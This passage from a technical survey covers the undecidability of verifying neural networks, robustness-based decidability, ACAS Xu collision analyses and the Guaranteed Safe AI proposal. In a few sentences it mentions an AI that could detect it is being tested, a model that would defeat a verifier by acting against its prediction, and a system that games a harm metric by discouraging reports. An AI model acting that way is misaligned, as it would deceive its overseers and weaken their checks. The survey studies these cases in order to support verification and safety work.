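The second assumption is mild, but the third leaves a real gap between the theorem and the transformers that people use.

Pérez and colleagues prove that a transformer with an encoder and a decoder can simulate every Turing machine. The decoder produces one vector at a time and reads all the earlier ones, so the number of steps is again unlimited. This proof also uses hard attention and assumes exact fractions with any number of digits. The transformer needs information about position, because without it the output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the input. It then cannot distinguish *ab* from *aabb* or determine whether the number of *a*'s is even.

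### Neural ODEs in discrete steps

For neural ODEs solved with Euler steps, undecidability follows from a short calculation. Let $N$ be the width-4 network that simulates a Turing machine, and consider the equation

$$z'=N(z)-z.$$

An Euler step of length 1 takes $z$ to $z+(N(z)-z)=N(z)$, so the steps run the program exactly. The classification by time limit therefore applies to Euler steps of neural ODEs with four coordinates. This does not prove the classification for the exact flow, which can behave differently from the steps, as it did for $z'=1-2z$.

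Bournez and colleagues state a similar theorem in five coordinates for a different numerical method, called splitting, which follows simpler equations in turn. A flow can never merge two states, whereas ReLU sends every negative number to 0. They therefore switch to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor $\alpha>0$ instead. Since

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\frac{\mathrm{leaky}(x)-\alpha x}{1-\alpha},$$

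a network can recover ReLU by keeping a copy of $x$, and this copy takes up the fifth coordinate. The right-hand side of the resulting equation also changes from one unit of time to the next.

The proof appears to have a gap. It treats each layer as invertible, but the simulating network is not invertible. The network resets its third coordinate to zero and replaces its flag with a maximum, and both operations map different states to the same state. No combination of invertible layers can do this. Simulating reversible programs instead might repair the argument. The calculation with Euler steps does not need invertible layers, so it still establishes the hardness of discretised neural ODEs.

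According to Bournez and colleagues, it is an open question whether the exact flow of a Lipschitz, piecewise linear differential equation can simulate every Turing machine. Neural ODEs with ReLU neurons are equations of this kind.

### Programs in continuous time

Polynomial differential equations can simulate every Turing machine. In outline, a map $f$ performs one step of the program, and the flow of the equations applies $f$ once per unit of time. The flow can do this with two copies of the state, $A$ and $B$. In the first half of each unit, $B$ stays still while $A$ moves to $f(B)$. In the second half, $A$ stays still while $B$ moves to $A$. The equations $s'=c$ and $c'=-s$, whose solutions are sine and cosine waves, provide a clock that switches between the two halves.

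A polynomial equation cannot hold a moving quantity perfectly still for a while, so each copy drifts slightly. One remedy is to store the tape as whole numbers and repeatedly apply the function

$$x-0.2\sin(2\pi x).$$

Near a whole number, this reduces the error to about a quarter of its size. For example, 3.1 becomes about 2.98. Extra coordinates can generate the sine, so the equations remain polynomial. However, the state is unbounded, because longer tapes need larger whole numbers. Base-4 fractions keep the state bounded, but the codes of different tapes can then be arbitrarily close, so rounding to the nearest valid code no longer works.

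*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009) explains that such simulations make questions about long-term behavior undecidable. If the flow from one state runs the program, then deciding whether that flow ever enters a given region would solve the halting problem. Other undecidable questions include whether a system is periodic and which starting states lead to a particular attractor.

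Undecidability can also come from the starting value alone, as it does with the equation $y'=0$, whose solutions are constant. For a given program, let the starting value be $2^{-m}$ if the program stops after $m$ steps and 0 if it never stops. A computer can calculate this number to any desired precision, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether $y$ is ever 0. We learn nothing about differential equations from this example. When a differential equation simulates a program, the starting value is simple, and the difficulty comes from how the solution evolves.

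Whether a system can simulate every Turing machine also depends on its number of coordinates. Two are enough for discrete-time maps, even piecewise-linear ones, and three are enough for smooth flows. In the plane, however, a flow's trajectory cannot cross itself, so one that keeps returning to the same line segment must spiral steadily inwards or outwards, which leaves too little freedom to store a tape. For differential equations whose velocity is constant on each of finitely many regions, reachability is decidable in the plane and undecidable in three dimensions.

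Some of these piecewise constant systems can switch regions infinitely often in a finite time. Bournez and Campagnolo cite a proof that such systems can recognise sets that no ordinary computer can, including the set of programs that halt. Applying a theorem about this model to a physical machine therefore takes some care.

A small change can also make reachability undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as many controllers do. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed. It can become undecidable with two clocks that run at different speeds.

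### Stability

Stability is a different kind of question, because it concerns every starting state at once. For a linear system $x_{t+1}=Ax_t$, there is a simple test. Every trajectory approaches zero exactly if all the eigenvalues of the matrix $A$ are less than 1 in absolute value. A saturated linear system also clips every coordinate to the interval from −1 to 1:

$$x_{t+1}=\sigma(Ax_t).$$

This is a recurrent network with no biases and no outside input. Without the clipping, checking stability is a routine calculation. But Vincent Blondel, Olivier Bournez, Pascal Koiran and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that no algorithm can decide, for every matrix $A$ with rational entries, whether the clipped system is stable.

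A stable system has to settle from every state, including states that don't encode a valid tape, so simulating a program from one starting state isn't enough to prove that stability is undecidable. The corresponding question about programs is whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration, which is also undecidable.

The result is consistent with the Lyapunov proofs described earlier, because each of them concerns a single system. But no program can both find a Lyapunov function for every stable system and recognise every unstable one, since such a program would decide stability.

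### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that undecidability extends to almost every question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on a program's results and not on how it is written, and at least one program has the property and at least one does not, then no algorithm can decide which programs have it. Two such properties are "returns 0 on some input" and "gives the same results as this other program".

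The proof reduces the halting problem to deciding the property. Suppose programs that never stop lack the property, and let $A$ be a program that has it. For any program $M$ and input $w$, we can write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$, ignores the result, and then does whatever $A$ does. If $M$ stops on $w$, the new program gives the same results as $A$ and so has the property. If $M$ runs forever on $w$, the new program also runs forever and lacks the property. Deciding the property would therefore decide whether $M$ stops on $w$. If programs that never stop do have the property, the same argument works with a program $A$ that lacks it.

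Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or questions with a time limit, such as whether the program stops within 1,000 steps. It also applies only to classes of systems that can express every program. Feedforward ReLU networks cannot do this, so their local robustness is decidable, even though it depends only on the function a network computes and some networks have it while others do not.

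### Proofs that remain possible

None of these theorems rules out a proof about a particular network. For example, the machine that adds 1 moves to the right past each 1 and stops at the first 0, so it stops on every string that contains a 0. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and runs of any length, and it also applies to the network that simulates the machine.

The undecidability results also do not rule out useful verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". Sälzer and colleagues note that existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete, so their theorem does not directly apply to those methods. Nobody can build a tool that is sound, always finishes and never returns "unknown" for a class of models that can express every program.

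It is also unclear how often trained networks resemble the ones in these proofs, which people designed to run programs. Pérez and colleagues point out that being able to represent every algorithm does not guarantee being able to learn algorithms in practice.

Restricting the class of models can make a property provable for every member. In 1984 John Hopfield studied continuous-time networks in which neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$ as much as $j$ influences $i$. Bournez and Campagnolo explain that every such network settles, whatever its weights, because a single formula defines an energy that falls over time. Networks that never increase the distance between two states may be another useful class. They cannot multiply by 4 to bring the next digit forward. Bournez and colleagues believe this makes reachability easier, but have not proved it.

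## Whether robustness or finite precision makes verification decidable

A network that simulates a Turing machine stores the machine's whole tape in the digits of a few numbers. No physical device can do this, because noise wipes out all but the leading digits and a computer has room for only finitely many. Accounting for noise or finite memory makes many verification questions decidable, but the answers can still take far too long to compute.

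### Reachability under small perturbations

Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, make the objection about noise precise. Take a system that moves in steps, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$. In its perturbed version, each new state can lie anywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of where $f$ would put it:

$$|x_{t+1}-f(x_t)|<\varepsilon.$$

A target is reachable under perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ if some sequence of such perturbations leads the system to the target. The question "Can the system get from $x$ to $y$?" is robust if all sufficiently small perturbations leave the answer unchanged. Blanc and Bournez call a system robust if this holds for every $x$ and $y$.

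The allowed perturbations include zero, so any target that the exact system reaches is still reachable under perturbation. A question therefore fails to be robust only when the exact system never reaches the target but the perturbed system can for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

For example, let $f(x)=x$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The exact system stays at 0 if it starts there, but perturbations of any size can move it all the way to 1. With $f(x)=x/2$, a perturbed system that starts at 0 stays within $2\varepsilon$ of 0. It cannot reach ½ if $\varepsilon\le\tfrac14$, so the question of whether it can reach ½ from 0 is robust. But this system still fails the definition for some pairs of points. Starting from 1, the exact system never reaches exactly 0, while perturbations of any size allow it to. Robustness is therefore more useful as a property of individual questions than of whole systems.

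For Turing machines, the perturbation can change any symbol more than $n$ cells from the head. A run that stops or loops forever within a fixed stretch of tape uses finitely many cells, so it isn't affected if $n$ is large enough. Only runs that use more and more tape can be sensitive to arbitrarily small perturbations.

### Why robust questions are decidable

Suppose $f$ is Lipschitz, the state stays in a closed box, and a computer can calculate $f$ exactly at rational points. Then one algorithm decides every robust question by running a simulation and a grid search in parallel.

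The simulation follows the exact trajectory and stops if it hits the target. The grid search covers the box with small cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever $f$ might map a point in the first into the second. It may draw extra arrows but never misses a real transition, so every real trajectory follows the arrows. If no path of arrows leads from the start to the target, the target is unreachable. Otherwise, the search tries again with smaller cells.

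If the answer to a robust question is "unreachable", then for some $\varepsilon$ even the perturbed system cannot reach the target. Following an arrow amounts to taking a slightly perturbed step, so once the cells are small enough compared with $\varepsilon$, the arrows cannot lead to the target either, and the grid search stops. If the answer is "reachable", the simulation stops. So for every robust question, one of the two procedures stops and gives the answer.

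For $f(x)=x/2$ and cells of radius $\delta$, Blanc and Bournez draw arrows from a cell with centre $c$ only to cells whose centres lie within $2.5\delta$ of $c/2$. Paths of arrows starting at 0 therefore stay within $6\delta$ of 0. With $\delta=1/16$ this bound is 0.375, which proves that ½ is unreachable. For $f(x)=x$, arrows join neighbouring cells however small the cells are, so neither search ever stops, even though 0 stays fixed and ½ is clearly unreachable from it.

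The grid search also yields a certificate, which is the set of cells reachable along the arrows. This set contains the start, excludes the target and traps the system even under small perturbations, much like a barrier certificate with a safety margin. The previous section showed that in any sound proof system, some safe recurrent networks have no proof of safety. If the proof system can check grid calculations and the network's state stays in a box, then arbitrarily small perturbations can make such a network unsafe.

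Blanc and Bournez extend these results to continuous-time and hybrid systems.

### Knowing whether a question is robust

According to Blanc and Bournez, people working on verification noticed that their tools usually finished despite the undecidability theorems. This led to a folklore conjecture that undecidability comes from sensitivity to small changes and never occurs in "real" systems.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a reachability question is robust. Suppose a program could. If a question were robust, the two searches would find the answer. If it were not, the answer would be "unreachable", because a target that the exact system reaches is always reachable under perturbations too. The program and the searches together would therefore settle every reachability question, including those that encode the halting problem.

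We don't need to know in advance whether a question is robust, because if either search stops, its answer is correct regardless. Robustness only guarantees that one of them will stop. While both are still running, we can't tell whether the question isn't robust or the cells are still too large.

An engineer who knows the size of the noise can avoid this uncertainty by asking a different question. If we enlarge the arrows to allow for perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ and make the cells small enough, a single grid calculation always shows either that no perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$ lead to the unsafe target or that some perturbations of size up to $2\varepsilon$ do. This requires no assumption about robustness, but it can require many cells. For example, a system with four coordinates between 0 and 1 needs 16 trillion cells if each is 0.0005 wide.

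### Delta-decidability

Even simple exact questions about logical formulas over the real numbers are undecidable if the formulas can contain the sine function. In 2012, Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke therefore allowed a tolerance, like the one that made verification of tanh networks decidable. For a chosen $\delta>0$, the solver returns either "safe", which is exactly true, or "unsafe under a change of at most $\delta$". If the system is safe but a change of at most $\delta$ would make it unsafe, either answer is acceptable.

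The solution of $z'=1-2z$ with $z(0)=0$ comes within about $10^{-9}$ of ½ in the first 10 units of time but doesn't reach it. If reaching ½ counts as unsafe, a solver with $\delta=0.001$ may therefore report "unsafe under a small change", but it must answer "safe" when $\delta=10^{-10}$.

The solver dReal implements this approach, and *Neural Lyapunov Control* used it as the falsifier. A false alarm in that setting leads to another round of training, but a "safe" answer needs no correction.

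The solver is guaranteed to finish only on formulas whose variables have bounded ranges, which excludes questions about unlimited time. Blanc and Bournez note that the logics in this work are not expressive enough to cover their own results. For unlimited time, they prove a related result, that a system is robust exactly when every target is either reachable or unreachable by a positive margin. Their algorithm may run forever, but when it stops it always answers the exact question, whereas a delta-decision solver always stops but may wrongly report that the exact system is "unsafe".

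### The cost of deciding robust questions

The memory that the grid search needs depends on how large a perturbation the question tolerates. Blanc and Bournez call a system polynomially robust if questions with $n$ digits tolerate perturbations of size $2^{-p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$. They prove that reachability for such a system is in PSPACE if $f$ is Lipschitz and computable in polynomial time and the state stays in a box.

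The number of cells can be exponential, so the algorithm can't store the whole grid. To check whether a path of at most $2^k$ arrows leads from one cell to another, it tries every cell as the midpoint and checks the two halves one after the other, reusing the same memory. With $2^{128}$ cells, this takes 128 levels, each storing about three cells, for a total of roughly 6 kilobytes. But the number of steps could reach about $2^{16{,}512}$, so a problem can be in PSPACE and still be impractical to solve.

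A better algorithm probably can't avoid this in every case. Blanc and Bournez also show how to translate any problem in PSPACE into a reachability question about a polynomially robust, piecewise linear system. A program with polynomial memory needs only polynomially many digits to store its tape, so perturbations beyond those digits don't affect the computation. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) proves corresponding completeness results for other classes of robust systems. These include discrete-time and continuous-time systems over the real numbers, for programs that can request their inputs to any desired precision.

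Bournez proved that safety problems for a single polynomial vector field are PSPACE-complete, and proves the same for predicting what such a field computes. Prediction is this hard even though each instance gives a time from which all runs with sufficiently small disturbances are guaranteed to agree. As with recurrent networks, the difficulty depends on how the time is written, and the problem is in P if the time is given in unary instead of binary.

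By a related argument, a program can decide such questions even without being given a time bound. Rounding each step to enough digits is a permitted disturbance, so the rounded run must eventually give the right answer. The rounded run also has only finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat them. A program can simulate it for more steps than there are states and then read the answer, storing only the current state and a counter.

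In these results, the permitted noise shrinks as the instances grow. Bournez cites work by Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen in which a fixed amount of noise reduces an analog computer to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. That makes a given device much easier to analyse in theory, although the number of distinguishable states still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Bournez also stresses that robustness is a condition on every sequence of disturbances. A run in floating-point arithmetic tests only one sequence, so it can't establish robustness.

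### Finite machines

Even without noise, reachability is decidable for a network run on a digital computer, because the network has finitely many states. A recurrent network whose state is four 32-bit numbers has at most $2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}$ states. If it receives no outside input and its arithmetic is deterministic, it must reach the target within that many steps or start repeating itself, so running it for $2^{128}$ steps would show whether it ever reaches the target. At a billion steps per second, this would take about $10^{22}$ years, and most networks have far more than four numbers in their state.

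In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) answer the point about finite memory by arguing that checking a finite computer requires a much bigger one, which in turn requires a bigger one still. This isn't quite right, because roughly $2M$ bits are enough to find out whether a computer with $M$ bits of memory ever stops from a given state. The checker simulates the computer and counts its steps up to $2^M$. The obstacle is time, since the number of steps can grow exponentially with $M$.

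Fixing the number of bits also makes it decidable whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one input. Sälzer and colleagues show that this problem is in NEXPTIME when the positional encoding is periodic, for both softmax and hard attention, and that it is NEXPTIME-hard when the positional encoding is arbitrary.

Finite precision therefore makes verification decidable but doesn't supply a usable method. Proofs that work in practice, such as those that use induction or a Lyapunov function, avoid checking states one by one, whether there are finitely or infinitely many.

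### From undecidability to the safety of AI

Some researchers have concluded from these theorems that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in revised form in 2021. It concerns a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The argument that its safety is unprovable needs four premises:

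- The AI is a program that can simulate every Turing machine.
- Some of the actions available to it harm people.
- Containing it requires an algorithm that, for every program and input, blocks the program if it would do harm and lets it run otherwise.
- Without such an algorithm, nobody can guarantee that an AI is safe.

No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will harm someone, by the same reduction that proves Rice's theorem. A program that runs a Turing machine $T$ in isolation and then harms someone does harm if and only if $T$ halts, so an algorithm that predicted harm in every case would solve the halting problem.

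This reduction is correct. The premise about Turing machines is an idealisation, because every real computer has finite memory. With a realistic premise, the problem becomes solvable in principle, but solving it is still far too slow in the worst case. The premise about harmful actions is hard to dispute for any AI that can act on the world.

Containment, as defined, demands much more than safety because it requires the controller to let every harmless program run. A controller that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless would not meet this definition, yet it would never let a harmful program through. For example, if $T$ runs forever, the program in the reduction is harmless and the controller must allow it, although nobody loses anything if the controller blocks it. In the terms used for verifiers, Alfonseca and colleagues prove that a controller cannot be both sound and complete,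 while safety requires only soundness.

The last premise is therefore false as a matter of logic. It could still be true in practice if no useful AI system can be among those with proofs, and Alfonseca and colleagues think none can. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligent machine would be written in a language that can express every program and would take the state of the world as its input. They also argue that solving problems such as epidemics and climate change rules out the restrictions that verification needs.

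This is a reasonable worry about current methods, but it doesn't follow from computability theory. Engineers write train-scheduling software in general-purpose languages too, and even a system that can run every program can have provable properties. For example, if a recurrent network simulates a universal Turing machine and clips each coordinate to $[0,1]$, a one-line proof shows that its coordinates stay in that range whatever program it runs, even though no algorithm can decide in every case whether the program will stop.

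The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs, including phone apps, without a formal guarantee of safety. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but their doubt would have to be based on what such a system could do and how it was built.

They also use busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping, to show how hard prediction can be. When they wrote the preprint, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine and checked the proof in Rocq (then called Coq). So people can sometimes settle every case of a given size in an undecidable class, but doing so for machines with only five states took decades.

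Public accounts have claimed more than the theorem proves. The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. A 2021 response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that the result does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems. More recently, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* used the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful models will behave unpredictably. Undecidability implies that if a model can run every program, no general method can answer certain questions about its behavior on different inputs, but some important properties of the model may still be decidable.

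### Building systems that can be proved safe

Melo and colleagues assume there is a judge function, a program that looks at an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary model whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But developers can start with parts that have been proved correct and combine them in ways that preserve correctness, which gives infinitely many systems that are correct by construction.

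Their simplest example is a filter. The system runs the model and passes its output to the judge. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a fixed, approved output instead. Every output the system returns therefore satisfies the judge, and the proof doesn't depend on how the model works. Undecidability is no obstacle because the filter doesn't have to predict what the model will do. But the system may return the fixed output so often that it is useless.

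The filter works only if the model finishes, because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. Melo and colleagues therefore propose that every AI system should be guaranteed to stop. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), claims too much unless the input is also limited. Suppose a program reads a number $n$, runs a fixed Turing machine for $n$ steps, and gives a bad output if the machine has stopped by then and a safe one otherwise. The program always stops, but it is safe on every input if and only if the Turing machine runs forever, so deciding whether such programs are safe is as hard as the halting problem.

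A fixed limit on the number of steps makes verification decidable, because the program can then read only a limited part of its input. Melo and colleagues suggest such a limit, with a counter that forces the system into a final state. The limit also blocks an argument they use to explain undecidability, in which a model runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. A model that must stop before the verifier would finish can't do this. But the limit doesn't necessarily make verification fast. Melo and colleagues give $2^{80}$ steps as an example of a tractable limit, which a computer performing a billion steps per second would need 38 million years to reach.

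Agents need more care because they call a model repeatedly. Each call stops after a maximum number of tokens, but the loop of calls may have no limit. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, if an agent may spend at most $1,000, a judge that approves each $10 payment separately would let it make a thousand payments, for a total of $10,000. The judge needs the history of the run as well as the latest output.

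Even then, the proof establishes only that the judge function accepted what the system did. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this function is the main difficulty in practice.

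## From a proved property to a safe system

A theorem about a network can be true even when the machine containing it is unsafe. The best-documented case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex.

### Collisions despite proved properties

Most proofs about ACAS Xu concern a single run of a network. One well-known property requires a turn whenever the other aircraft, called the intruder, is directly ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. This property doesn't guarantee collision avoidance, because a network could satisfy it by commanding a left turn one second and a right turn the next, and the aircraft would zigzag almost straight into the intruder.

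Finding out whether the aircraft stay apart requires analysing the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that this loop is safe but found collisions. They analysed the 45 early-prototype networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Their results don't apply to the lookup table the networks were meant to replace, or to later versions of the system.

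The assumptions about the aircraft are generous. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft receiving advisories also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors and follows every advisory exactly and at once, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. An encounter starts outside the networks' range of 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles. Coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation counts as a collision, though strictly it is a near mid-air collision. A real system would also have to cope with sensor noise, slow pilots and turning intruders, so a failure under these assumptions is hard to excuse.

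The method avoids analysing the networks' layers. It rounds the state to a grid before passing it to a network, which leaves finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can simply run the network on each one that matters. The search goes backwards from the collisions. By symmetry, one can place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, and divide the possible positions, speeds and headings at the moment of collision into cells. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and with five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, this gives

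$$4\times11\times12\times240\times5\times2=1{,}267{,}200$$

cells. For each cell, the program computes all the states that could have led there one second earlier. The equations of motion are linear while the turn rate is fixed, so this step is straightforward. The program then runs the networks on the rounded earlier states, and discards those for which the advisory would have been different.

The program repeats this step, tracing each collision back in time until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are out of range, where an encounter can begin. If no collision traces back to a state where an encounter can begin, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, the program replays the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the collision doesn't happen in the replay, the program makes the grid finer and tries again.

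The first attempt found collisions within about a minute, and the original networks had them too. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused the collision.

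Random testing would have had trouble finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. At constant altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations with shrinking separation, the aircraft guided by the networks never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a collision, while the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

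Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing how many near-collisions occur in simulation with and without them. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as one did when it turned an aircraft back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran proved safety for part of the range, where the aircraft guided by the networks flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, but it covers only the version with rounded inputs and checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, the gap between them shrinks by 2,400 feet from one check to the next, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. The collisions they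 found are real despite the once-a-second checks, because they occur at moments that were checked.

ACAS Xu remains a benchmark in the main verification competition, where each instance is still a condition on a network's inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues report that a new specification format, released in 2026, can describe several evaluations of the same network. In principle, benchmark designers could also use it to pose questions about short closed loops.

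### Closed loops in the 2026 ARCH competition

A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, already tests tools on closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, each with a neural network controller.

One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The intruder starts about 130 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards it. For most advisories the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the specification covers every choice. The tools simplified this by assuming that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach, which tried both, agreed on every answer:

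| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

A violation in either column refutes the specification, because the pilot is allowed to fly that way. The proofs are weaker than they look because the acceleration that is worst at one moment may not be worst overall. A different choice could lead to a different advisory later.

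The specification also doesn't match the danger very well. The encounter starts 25 seconds before the aircraft overlap horizontally, but the specification requires 100 feet of vertical separation only during the first ten seconds, so the proofs stop before the aircraft meet. By the benchmark's definitions, the violations in the table aren't near-collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from overlapping horizontally.

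Assumptions about timing changed whether a network met its specification on another benchmark, in which the network controls a pendulum. Three tools proved the specification for a controller that reads the state 20 times a second and holds its output constant in between. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification.

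The systems are small, with at most 12 state coordinates and no more than about a thousand neurons in any controller. The specifications cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. One of the largest systems is a quadrotor that has to reach a given altitude and stay there for the rest of a five-second run. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each of the six uncertain starting values was made 100 times narrower.

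Two problems show how quickly the bounds can loosen. CORA's proof for a cart balancing a pole covers 40% of the intended range in each of four coordinates, or 2.6% of the intended starting set. No tool has verified that a spacecraft docking with another keeps to a speed limit that depends on the distance between them, although simulations suggest that it does. Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach has become much faster on some benchmarks.

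The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary robot-navigation controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### Specifying what we want

The right specification for ACAS Xu was easy to write down but hard to prove. For many other systems, the harder part is writing down the right specification. Local robustness is easy to state because it needs only an image, a label and a distance. But it covers only images within that distance of the chosen ones, and a classifier on a real road will also receive images outside that range.

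"This chatbot gives no harmful advice" has no agreed formal definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate several difficulties. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world outside the conversation. A painkiller dose that is safe for most people may be dangerous for someone who takes another medicine. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a large network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

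A common workaround is to use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as requiring that users rarely report being harmed. A system that optimises hard for this requirement could meet it by discouraging reports. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people or machines aim for it.

Another option, included by Dalrymple and colleagues, is to train a network to recognise harm and use its output in an otherwise formal specification. As with a judge function, a proof that a system meets the specification is then only as reliable as the network. A system that searches through many plans for one that passes is likely to find some that pass only because the network fails to recognise the harm.

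Sometimes it helps to specify the behavior of the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define exactly when a camera network has recognised a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" can be defined mostly in terms of geometry. This simpler specification is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the car and its surroundings.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build such proofs for AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts:

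- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- **A specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The evidence need not be absolute. If $M$ is the world model, the verifier may instead prove a bound of the form

$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{the system violates the specification})\le\delta,$$

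where society decides how small $\delta$ has to be. The world model can also be a whole collection of models, in which case the bound should take all of them into account. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the scale runs from having none, through a black-box simulator trained on data, to models that experts have audited or that somebody has proved consistent with the laws of physics.

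The first argument for the proposal is that testing is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on later inputs resembling the tested ones. They may not if people attack the system, if the system itself changes the world, or if it can detect that it is being tested.

The verifier may not have to analyse the AI. It could instead check each plan the AI proposes against the world model before anyone carries it out. The AI can then be of any size and completely opaque, and undecidability is no obstacle, as with the output filter that Melo and colleagues describe. Developers can also make the verifier's task easier by approving actions for only a short period and keeping a simple, trusted backup controller ready to take over.

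The proposal looks strongest for narrow systems. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI translates a program from C into Rust, with a proof that the two programs do the same thing. The world model then contains little more than the permitted inputs and the abilities of an attacker. Other examples are a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and a chip that works only in a permitted location.

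Formal proofs about software are rare because they have always needed a great deal of specialist labour. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to take over much of it. They describe a system that translates mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements, tries to prove them, and trains on its successes. It would interact only with a theorem prover, which they think would limit the risk from the system itself. Murray's Rocq proofs, which Claude Code helped to write, are an early sign that this is realistic. A program of a few hundred lines can check such proofs, but it can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended, so somebody still has to examine the specification and the world model.

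### Does the world fit into a model?

Most criticism of the proposal concerns the world model. Critics argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, so a proof can cover only a rough approximation of the world. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single cell, a bacterium with a deliberately minimal genome, covered 20 minutes of its life.

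The best reply is that a model needs only enough detail for its specification. A DNA synthesiser that must never make smallpox has to compare sequences, but it doesn't have to simulate a patient. This answers the objection for narrow specifications. But the synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, so its guarantee is far weaker than "makes nothing harmful".

Nobody can predict people's behavior accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling a set of possible actions and proving that a property holds for all of them. This is sound if the set includes everything people might actually do, but the larger the set, the fewer properties can be proved. Bak and Tran point out that no collision-avoidance system can be safe against a faster intruder that maneuvers with hostile intent. Safety therefore can't be proved if the model allows every maneuver. Their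 own model allows only straight flight, which leaves out most of what pilots do.

A proof can also allow for errors in the model itself. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A system proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

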